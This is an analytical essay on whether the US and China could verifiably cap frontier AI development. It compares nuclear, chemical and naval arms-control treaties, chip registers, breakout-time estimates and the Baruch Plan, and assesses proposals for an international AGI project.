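Export controls leave the countries that already lead in AI free to race one another. A limit on how powerful their own systems could become would address that race directly. But neither the United States nor China would keep to such a limit for long without checks to show whether the other was doing the same.

States can verify the limits themselves. They agree on a cap, watch each other with satellites, spies or visiting inspectors, and retaliate against anyone who cheats. A neutral agency may help with the monitoring, but it cannot stop a violation. The alternative is an international inspectorate with some control of its own, which might, for example, include the power to block any very large training run it has not approved.

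The treaties on American and Russian nuclear missiles relied on the two states to check each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to an international inspectorate, because an independent agency sends the inspectors. But even that agency can only report a violation and leave its members to respond.

### Have great powers ever done this?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers agreed to verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no military substitute. They don't count promises by small countries, bans on weapons that another weapon could replace, or limits on how many weapons a country deploys rather than on what it may develop.

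| Treaty | What it limited | Checks | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Number, size and guns of battleships, and tonnage of aircraft carriers | Notice of new ships, but no inspections | Cruisers, submarines and aircraft, in part | Mostly held until it lapsed in 1936 after Japan pulled out |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon | Mainly satellites and telescopes | Missiles on land and at sea | No known weapon in orbit |
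| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | None | Nuclear weapons | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote sensors | More attacking missiles | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, exchanges of data, and on-site inspections until 2001 | Longer-range missiles, and missiles on ships and aircraft | Both sides destroyed their missiles, but the treaty ended in 2019 |
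| START I, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Number of deployed long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, exchanges of data and on-site inspections | None, but each side kept a large arsenal | Deep cuts, then expiry in February 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Inspections by an international agency | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but a few governments cheated |

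### Germs and gas

The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention did not think anyone could verify compliance, so they included no inspections. Western governments had little use for biological weapons because germs may infect the attacker's own side, and British analysts expected them to have a "negligible additional deterrent effect" beyond that of the hydrogen bomb.

Soviet leaders apparently saw more use for biological weapons. Soon after signing the treaty, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and by the late 1980s the whole secret programme employed perhaps 60,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir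 Pasechnik, who headed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

This weakens part of Emery-Xu and colleagues' explanation, which is that countries could sign without checks because violations would not seriously threaten their security. A government doesn't employ 60,000 people on a weapon it considers useless. The Soviet Union had a substitute and cheated anyway, so a substitute may help persuade a government to sign without persuading it to comply. Diplomats later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, which Wasil and colleagues attribute to concern about companies' proprietary information.

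The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that great powers can accept inspections. Since 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have visited depots and chemical plants in the United States, Russia and elsewhere. By July 2023, members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared, more than 90% of which was Russian or American.

OPCW inspectors have been less successful at finding what governments hide. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Russia reported in 2017 that it had destroyed its last stocks. The next year someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed, and Britain blamed the Russian state.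 Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds every major power and has what Emery-Xu and colleagues call an "intrusive verification regime" in their appendix, a list of arms control treaties since 1868. Their statement that the appendix contains no precedent for verified limits that would constrain the major powers is therefore too strong. The convention does not refute their narrower claim, because nuclear and conventional weapons could do most of what gas could do.

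### Space, missiles and missile defences

The superpowers gave up little under the Outer Space Treaty, since a missile on the ground was a cheaper and more reliable way to deliver a bomb than a satellite. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the treaty is simple to verify because space is transparent. However, a satellite's contents are harder to check than its orbit.

The ABM Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors at two sites, and from 1974 to 100 at one site. Satellites could check compliance. In 1983 they detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

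Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the ABM Treaty as a limit on deployment, but it also banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. So for 30 years, two great powers accepted limits on developing a technology that might have become very important. However, missile defences did not work well at the time, and an attacker could overwhelm them by building more missiles. The United States withdrew when it thought a useful defence had become possible.

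Nuclear missiles, by contrast, worked and had no substitute. START I still limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors could make routine visits as well as short-notice visits to suspicious sites. They also kept a permanent watch at certain missile plants, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. New START dropped the permanent watch but allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

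The appendix wrongly lists only "national technical means", a country's own satellites and sensors, for START I and New START, omitting their on-site inspections. It also omits the on-site inspections allowed by the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty. These errors matter because on-site inspections are the best evidence that a great power will let a rival's officials into its military bases.

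Even so, the START treaties limited the number of weapons but left both countries free to design better warheads and missiles, and each could still destroy the other. The INF Treaty went further by eliminating a whole class of missile. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years but kept many others that could reach the same targets. The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty.

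The partial test ban of 1963, which the appendix omits, came closer to restricting development. It stopped American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, but all three countries kept testing underground, which the treaty allowed.

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably the closest thing to an exception. Battleships were then the main measure of sea power. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap many of theirs, build almost no new ones for ten years, and make none heavier than 35,000 tons. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships in total, and Japan could keep 315,000.

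The agreement had no inspectors, but it hardly needed them for battleships, which took about three years to build in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch. A rival that noticed a violation had time to build its own. But some countries built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed, and competition moved into cruisers and submarines until a second treaty limited those too in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, then secretly built the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old limit.

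Cruisers, submarines and aircraft could do some of a battleship's work, but few admirals in 1922 thought they could replace it. Whether the treaty counts against the claim therefore depends on how good a substitute has to be. This weakens the argument in general, because nearly every weapon has some alternative, and it is easy to decide after a treaty succeeds that the weapon it limited was replaceable.

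The claim holds in a narrower form. Great powers have never accepted lasting, verified limits on developing a weapon that they believed could decide a war and that nothing else could replace. They have, however, accepted intrusive inspections, deep cuts in weapons they valued, and limits on developing weapons that did not yet work.

Whether the leading powers would accept a verified limit on AI depends largely on what it would cover. A ban on all military AI would have no precedent. A cap on only the largest training runs would be more like the INF Treaty, because smaller models would remain available for most purposes. But the comparison fails if the largest models can do something decisive that smaller ones cannot.

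### Checks that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame the rarity of such agreements mainly on a conflict between transparency and security. A country will not limit its weapons unless it can see that its rival is doing so too. But the access that would reveal cheating may also show the rival where the weapons are and how to destroy or defeat them. An agreement is possible only if

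least access that would reveal cheating ≤ most access that a country can safely give.

They find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had good reason to worry that inspections would help its enemies, because American intelligence agencies used the United Nations inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

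The conflict is more severe for some weapons than for others. A rival usually knows where missile silos are, so counting them gives away little, but no country would report the positions of its missile submarines. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the conflict worse for cyber weapons, because even listing them would compromise them.

Negotiators have found ways to let inspectors verify one fact without revealing others. Under New START, the host country covered the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a factory cover sensitive equipment during a challenge inspection, but the US Congress still passed a law in 1998 that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

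A giant AI data centre is visible from space, so admitting that it exists reveals nothing new. But the model's parameters, the training methods and the work that military customers are doing there are secret. An inspector who could read all of these would know whether the developer was cheating, but could also steal the model.

### What could inspectors learn about AI?

A chip register would record every advanced chip from the factory to the data centre. Because so few factories make these chips, a register could show fairly reliably how many each country has, though not how the chips are being used. Response times could also help confirm where a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that replies to a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from it. Registers would work best for future chips, since nobody has kept such records for the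 millions already sold and smugglers have moved some of them.

Inspectors visiting a data centre could check the chips against the register and look at how the chips are linked, since training usually needs faster connections than answering customers' questions. Satellite images and electricity records could help find undeclared sites.

Developers could also report their large training runs, but someone would have to check the reports. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would test whether that record could have produced the snapshots.

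Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 50,000 of them, or 5%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 90 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 50,000 is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. This calculation assumes that the register is complete and that nobody can tamper with the snapshots.

Neither assumption is safe yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices, and protection for whistleblowers, who might expose a secret AI project as Pasechnik exposed the Soviet bioweapons program. According to the paper, however, engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested much of the necessary technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that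 the security features also create a dilemma. A rival will trust a monitoring device only if it can study how the device works, but that knowledge makes the device easier to sabotage.

Choosing what to measure is also a problem. A cap on training operations is easier to check than a rule about acceptable purposes, because inspectors can count operations without judging anyone's intentions. But a developer can make a training run harder to notice by spreading it over more time or several sites. The developer can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which a cap on training wouldn't cover.

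Chinese and American researchers have begun to work on these problems together. On 24 November 2026 a group of Chinese, American and other scholars published a paper on the possibilities and limits of cooperation. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) is an introductory survey of methods that a country could use alone and methods that need the other's consent.

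### Five tests

Emery-Xu and colleagues think any proposal for verified limits has to answer five questions:

1. How long would it take to discover a violation?
2. How long would a cheat need to gain a decisive advantage, known as its breakout time?
3. Could other countries stop the violation in the time between?
4. Would any major power be worse off than before if the agreement collapsed?
5. How could countries get from their present position to the agreement?

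The first three should be considered together, as they are in nuclear inspections, because discovery and response must both fit within the breakout time. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and a run ten times larger would produce a decisive system. A country secretly diverts 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the larger run takes about 289 days.

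Inspectors check the register every 90 days and have an 80% chance each time of noticing that the chips are missing. Governments then need 90 days to confirm the finding and stop the run. The inspectors must therefore notice by day 199, which leaves time for two inspections even if the country starts cheating just after an inspection. The chance that both inspections miss the chips is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the treaty has a 96% chance of working.

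Small changes in the assumptions can ruin this result.

| Situation | Breakout time | Inspections in time to help |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hidden chips | 289 days | Two |
| 300,000 hidden chips | 96 days | None |
| 100,000 hidden chips, after better methods cut the operations needed by three quarters | 72 days | None |
| A country openly expels the inspectors and uses a data centre as large as Colossus 2 | 25 days | None needed, but governments have only 25 days to respond |

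Ho and colleagues estimated a halving every eight months. At that rate, better methods would shorten the breakout time to 72 days in 16 months. Negotiators could make up for the lost time with more frequent checks and a response agreed in advance. With weekly checks and governments able to act within 14 days, inspectors would have eight chances to catch the 72-day run in time. A country that broke the treaty openly would be harder to stop, because it would already have the chips. The treaty would have to limit the total computing power at each site as well as the size of each run.

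The largest uncertainty is the breakout time. Physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb requires, but nobody knows how many computing operations would produce a decisive AI system, or whether any number would.

Countries could respond to a violation by cutting off the supply of new chips, imposing sanctions or attacking the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would probably sabotage any project that seemed about to give one country dominance. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest keeping large data centres visible and vulnerable by borrowing a clause from the ABM Treaty, in which each side promised not to hide its weapons from the other's satellites. This might work for civilian sites above ground. But attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centre could start a war, and governments that expect an attack will have a reason to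 build underground.

### Would a cap keep the race close?

A country that observes a cap while its rival catches up will have lost its lead if the agreement collapses. Emery-Xu and colleagues make this part of a wider argument against caps. Without a cap, they argue, the leading developer might pull so far ahead that nobody could overtake it, and it could then take precautions without risking its lead. A cap would hold several developers just below a major advance, where each would be tempted to cheat or to skip precautions.

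A cap that shrinks the leader's lead and then fails could make disaster much more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's highest safety level is its lead divided by its rival's enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%. If the cap reduces the lead to 0.1 and then fails, the chance rises to 90%.

But that formula describes a race already under way. While a cap holds, developers cannot win by rushing to build something larger, so they have less reason to skip tests. The top American companies also have little lead to protect at the moment, either over each other or over China. And if developers use the pause to learn how to make powerful systems safe, precautions may set them back less when the race resumes.

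A cap set far below the dangerous level would also leave more time to respond. In the example above, if a decisive system needed 10²⁸ operations instead of 10²⁷, the country with 100,000 hidden chips would take almost eight years. The objection is therefore strong against a poorly monitored cap just below the dangerous level, but much weaker against a well-monitored one set far below it. Choosing such a cap is difficult because nobody knows where the dangerous level is.

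Levelling the race might also make an agreement possible. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions that would slow China's progress if China refuses a mutual limit. The leader, however, would have to give up an advantage it may expect to keep. President Harry Truman, for example, insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, even though the physicist Robert Oppenheimer argued that it soon would, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

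### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The American and Chinese governments now talk regularly about AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in their name for the subject, which the American statement calls "super intelligence".

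US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue between the two countries includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

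The leaders met again in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day, Bessent announced a more specific understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved. He said competition would not affect this understanding (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

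Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI goes beyond the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but by late November neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026). Compliance would be very hard to verify because an army can have a person approve each attack during an inspection and change the software the same afternoon, so the breakout time is close to zero.

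The incident channel is also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not explain who will staff it or what will happen after an alert. The channel could still help if an American model accidentally broke into a Chinese network, since a prompt warning might keep China from treating the break-in as an attack. But China would learn only what the United States chose to report through it.

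As of early December 2026, the two governments had publicly discussed risks, testing and warnings, but had announced no cap on AI development and no inspections. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact would set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and would not require the two countries to trust each other. The Cold War superpowers signed most of their treaties while they were still enemies, which supports her point about trust. But they moved slowly, setting up their hotline in 1963 and not inspecting each other's missile bases until 1988.

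## Could a single international body hold the most advanced AI?

An inspector who sees enough of a country's AI programme to catch it cheating may also see enough to steal its best model. An international monopoly would avoid much of this problem by leaving no national programmes to inspect. One body, answerable to many governments, would build and run the most advanced AI, and those governments would forbid anyone else to do so. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

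### Why inspection looked hopeless in 1946

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. The group's chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a federal agency that built dams and power stations. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three business executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan and became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

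The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would not work. The same mines, enrichment plants and reactors can supply either power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what a government intended to do with its uranium. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would not recognise a factory that used a new method.

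The political objection mattered even more. If each country ran its own plants, each would fear that the others were about to convert theirs, which would give it a reason to start a secret bomb programme.

### What the Authority would own

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or control everything that could bring a country close to a bomb and license the rest.

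| Only the Authority | Countries and companies, under licence |
|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium mining and refining | Radioactive materials for medicine and research |
| Plants that enrich uranium | Small research reactors |
| Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Power reactors that run on "denatured" fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Other nuclear research |

The consultants were too optimistic about denatured fuel, which was supposed to contain a substance that made it useless for bombs until a factory removed it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that this is not technically possible, although experts at the time believed it was.

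Ownership would make inspection much simpler. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anybody else's mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The consultants could rely on this because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The Authority would also do its own research, including on bombs, so that it always knew at least as much as a potential cheat.

It would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries to keep a "strategic balance". No UN guard could stop a government from seizing the plants on its own soil. But the seizure would be obvious, and other countries would have similar plants within their borders and some time to respond. The consultants thought it might take two or three years to make a few bombs from fuel taken from a licensed power reactor.

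### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan to the UN. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing that punishment. He warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

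According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch made two other changes. He left mining and refining to private industry, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. The United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only leverage was the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

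Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that disarmament come first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would therefore have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote was not enough to put it into effect.

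### Why the plan failed

According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, the United States and the Soviet Union each refused to give up something important. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and wanted the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union would not surrender its veto. Wallace's criticism suggests that fairer terms might have helped. The veto, at least, was probably not worth fighting over, because the only real way to punish a great power was war, and starting one required no vote.

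Soviet documents make it doubtful that better terms would have been enough. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in November 1946 he did approve a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But he also wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly, and proposing a reasonable-sounding alternative served that purpose. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

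Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced too many obstacles for better diplomacy alone to have saved it. The Soviet Union would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its survival. Many American officials also saw little need for a deal because they expected to stay ahead for years, but the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

This is probably the best explanation, though a single case can't show that such a plan must always fail. The consultants had found a way to make inspection easier once everyone had joined, but no way to reach that point with both countries feeling safe.

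### Counting chips instead of reading programs

For AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues would have an international body control the supply of advanced chips instead of uranium. The body would pool the chips in its own data centres and keep its best training methods secret. Researchers elsewhere could still write code and analyse data, but nobody could create the most powerful systems without the body's computers.

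Letting only one international body hold the most advanced AI would require less intrusive monitoring than capping the size of training runs. If a treaty let each country own a million chips but capped its training runs, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing, which would bring them close to secret models and military work. If only the international body could own more than 10,000 linked chips, inspectors could identify a violation by finding a larger cluster anywhere else, without examining any programs.

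The advantage is smaller for AI than it was for uranium, because large clusters have many legitimate uses. Hardly any business depended on uranium in 1946, but AI companies now need enormous data centres to serve their customers. The body would have to take over that business too, or let companies keep their data centres and check that they weren't training new models in them. Limiting commercial chips to slower connections might help, since training usually needs fast ones. The limit on cluster size would also have to fall as training methods improved.

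### A lead too large to challenge

The Baruch Plan relied on punishment, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an AI monopoly could rely partly on its lead, because a rival with no hope of catching up has little reason to try. They think that if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, even other great powers might be unable to compete. A body that far ahead could also stop to test its systems without losing its lead.

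If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer that trains with three times as much as its nearest rival is roughly 13 months ahead, and one that trains with ten times as much is roughly 27 months ahead. The real lead would probably be shorter, because rivals can learn from published research and from a model's answers, as Chinese developers have. An international body would therefore have to limit what it published and monitor how people used its models.

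That conflicts with the offer of wide access to the benefits, which would attract members. A lead also does not deter a small group that wants help with a biological weapon and does not care about being first. If fairly modest AI could give that help, Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that some form of global verification would still be necessary.

### A shared laboratory or a true monopoly?

People often call for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Countries share the cost of CERN's machines, but any of them may build its own. A similar laboratory for AI could give university researchers far more computing power and do useful work on safety. It would not stop a race to build advanced AI, and if it built leading models, it would add another competitor.

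Three recent proposals differ mainly in how they would treat AI development by others.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies to build large data centres and train the most advanced models. It rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable. It compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with its allies, rather than to CERN, because advanced AI matters so much for national security.

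Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further. It proposes that the United States and eight other countries found a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and members would ban all other training of frontier models. Non-member countries that also stopped such training would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI.

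*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one way to end a treaty that had restricted AI development. The signatories would build advanced AI together, while the old limits continued to apply to everyone else.

| | Allied partnership | Forethought's project | Global project after a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, allies and Western companies | Nine founders, with others invited to buy shares | The treaty's signatories |
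| Development elsewhere | Rivals such as China keep their own programmes | Banned for members, and outsiders who continue lose AI trade | Still under the treaty's limits |
| Is it a monopoly? | No | Only if China and other rivals accept the ban | Yes, if all the leading powers have signed |

Forethought's model for such a body is Intelsat, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat is a real example of countries jointly owning an important commercial technology. But *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that it faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and that its owners privatised it in 2001. Losing its monopoly on telephone links was harmless, but a body created to prevent an AI race would fail at its purpose if it lost its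 monopoly on advanced AI.

### Could one country capture it?

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would have 15% between them, so the United States would barely reach two thirds of the votes even if they all sided with it. Shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies bought all the 23% on general sale and the body left those shares out of the count, the United States would have 67.5% by itself and would need only the consent of five other founders to make a major decision.

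Voting rules may not matter much to a government that controls the buildings. Half of the data centres would be on American soil, which is far from the balance that the consultants wanted in 1946. The United States could also exclude junior partners, as it did when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system in 2019.

A seizure would also give less warning than in 1946. A government that took over a data centre with a finished model could use the model that day, whereas one that took over a uranium plant would still have had months of work to do.

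Forethought therefore proposes to encrypt the model's parameters and divide them among the founders, so that nobody can unlock them without the consent of six of the nine. Cryptographers know how to split a key this way. In the simplest version, any two holders can recover the key together. The key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives a different point on the line. A holder with one point learns nothing about the key, because lines in every direction pass through that point, but two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. To require six holders, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

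The parameters are most vulnerable when the model runs, because the computers must then decrypt them and whoever controls the machines may be able to copy them. That is one reason Forethought also wants switches that would let the leaders of every founding country shut the data centres down.

Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a similar lock on training. A large training run would start only if each major power supplied its key, much as launching a nuclear weapon often takes two people. They think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own. They also suggest a low-tech safeguard of putting the data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons.

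These safeguards can leave the body unable to act. Suppose nine countries each have a 90% chance of approving a training run, independently of the others. If all nine must agree, the run goes ahead only 39% of the time. If six are enough, it goes ahead 99% of the time, but up to three countries may have to accept a decision they consider dangerous. If each capital has a shutdown switch, each leader can also use it to threaten the others.

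### One body, one failure

Even a body that no single country controlled would hold extraordinary power. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that if AGI quickly led to much more capable systems, the first project to build it could become a world government in practice. The project could automate most of the economy, build an army and stop anyone else from developing similar AI. They call this argument speculative, and it depends on very rapid progress.

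One argument for preferring a coalition of democracies to a single government is that several leaders are less likely to all want to become autocrats. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting this, the chance that four of them all do is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent and that all four would have to join in. The ambitions may not be independent, because the same political mood can spread through several democracies at once, and the leader of a country with half the votes may not need all the others to join.

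A coalition like Forethought's would also leave out most of humanity, since its nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's people. Forethought admits that this is unjust but thinks a more representative body would be unachievable. MacAskill and Hadshar would at least make the arrangement temporary, requiring members to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years.

A monopoly would also put all the most dangerous work in one place. A thief would need to break into only one organisation, and a mistake in how it trained its models could affect every country that used them. Competitors sometimes find each other's errors, but a monopoly would have no competitors to do this. It would also have no rival about to release first, so it could take as long as it liked to look for its own errors. The more of the danger comes from haste, the stronger the case for a monopoly.

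### Would the leading powers join?

The United States has the most to give up, and its government has said that it rejects global control of AI. Forethought argues that other countries could bargain by offering to share the cost, supply talented researchers and guarantee chip supplies. If Washington refused, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chip factories need. Forethought concedes that such threats are far from anything governments would do today, but expects that to change if they come to believe AGI is close.

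China is the other obstacle. Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would not accept that. China would have to stop its own most advanced work and buy a minority share in a project dominated by its main rival, so it would probably refuse. The project would then have a monopoly only among friendly countries, and the most important race, the one with China, would continue.

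A few people want to start with the two rivals instead. Rufo Guerreschi, who heads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, is campaigning to persuade President Trump to lead a US–China treaty. This plan at least involves the right countries. Zaidi and Dafoe found that very radical proposals can become official policy when a technology frightens people enough, as nuclear weapons did after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and even those bombings did not lead to an agreement in 1946.

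### If one developer simply wins

A monopoly could also arise without anyone agreeing to it. Training a model costs roughly the same however many people use it. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers must recover $100 from each, while one with a billion customers needs $10. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model, which may attract more customers. If its models also speed up its research, its lead could keep growing. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a monopoly may be the natural result, and perhaps safer than a close race.

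Evidence from late 2026 supports only part of this forecast. Only three companies make the very best models, so the cost of competing seems to have kept most others out of the lead. But economies of scale have so far produced a small group of close rivals instead of a single leader, which may be the worst case for safety. Open-weight models are also only months behind. The strongest reason to expect a single winner is that AI now does a growing share of AI research, but this has not yet given any company a lasting lead.

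A technical monopoly also does not automatically bring political control. The United States kept its nuclear monopoly until 1949, yet James Byrnes, the secretary of state, found that the bomb gave him little leverage in talks with the Soviet Union. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs as late as 1947, so its restraint in those years is weak evidence of how a country would act with an overwhelming advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues see no reason to expect the winner of an AI race to show similar restraint.

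Control by a single country or company has the weakest claim to legitimacy of all the ways to govern AI. An international body would at least have the consent of the governments that joined it. A dominant country would answer only to its own citizens, if it answered to anyone, and a dominant company would answer only to its owners. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that corporate boards were never meant to restrain political power, and that a chief executive with AGI might ignore the board. They expect the company's government to step in before that happens. That government would then take control of the most powerful technology in the world in a hurry, with no other country involved.
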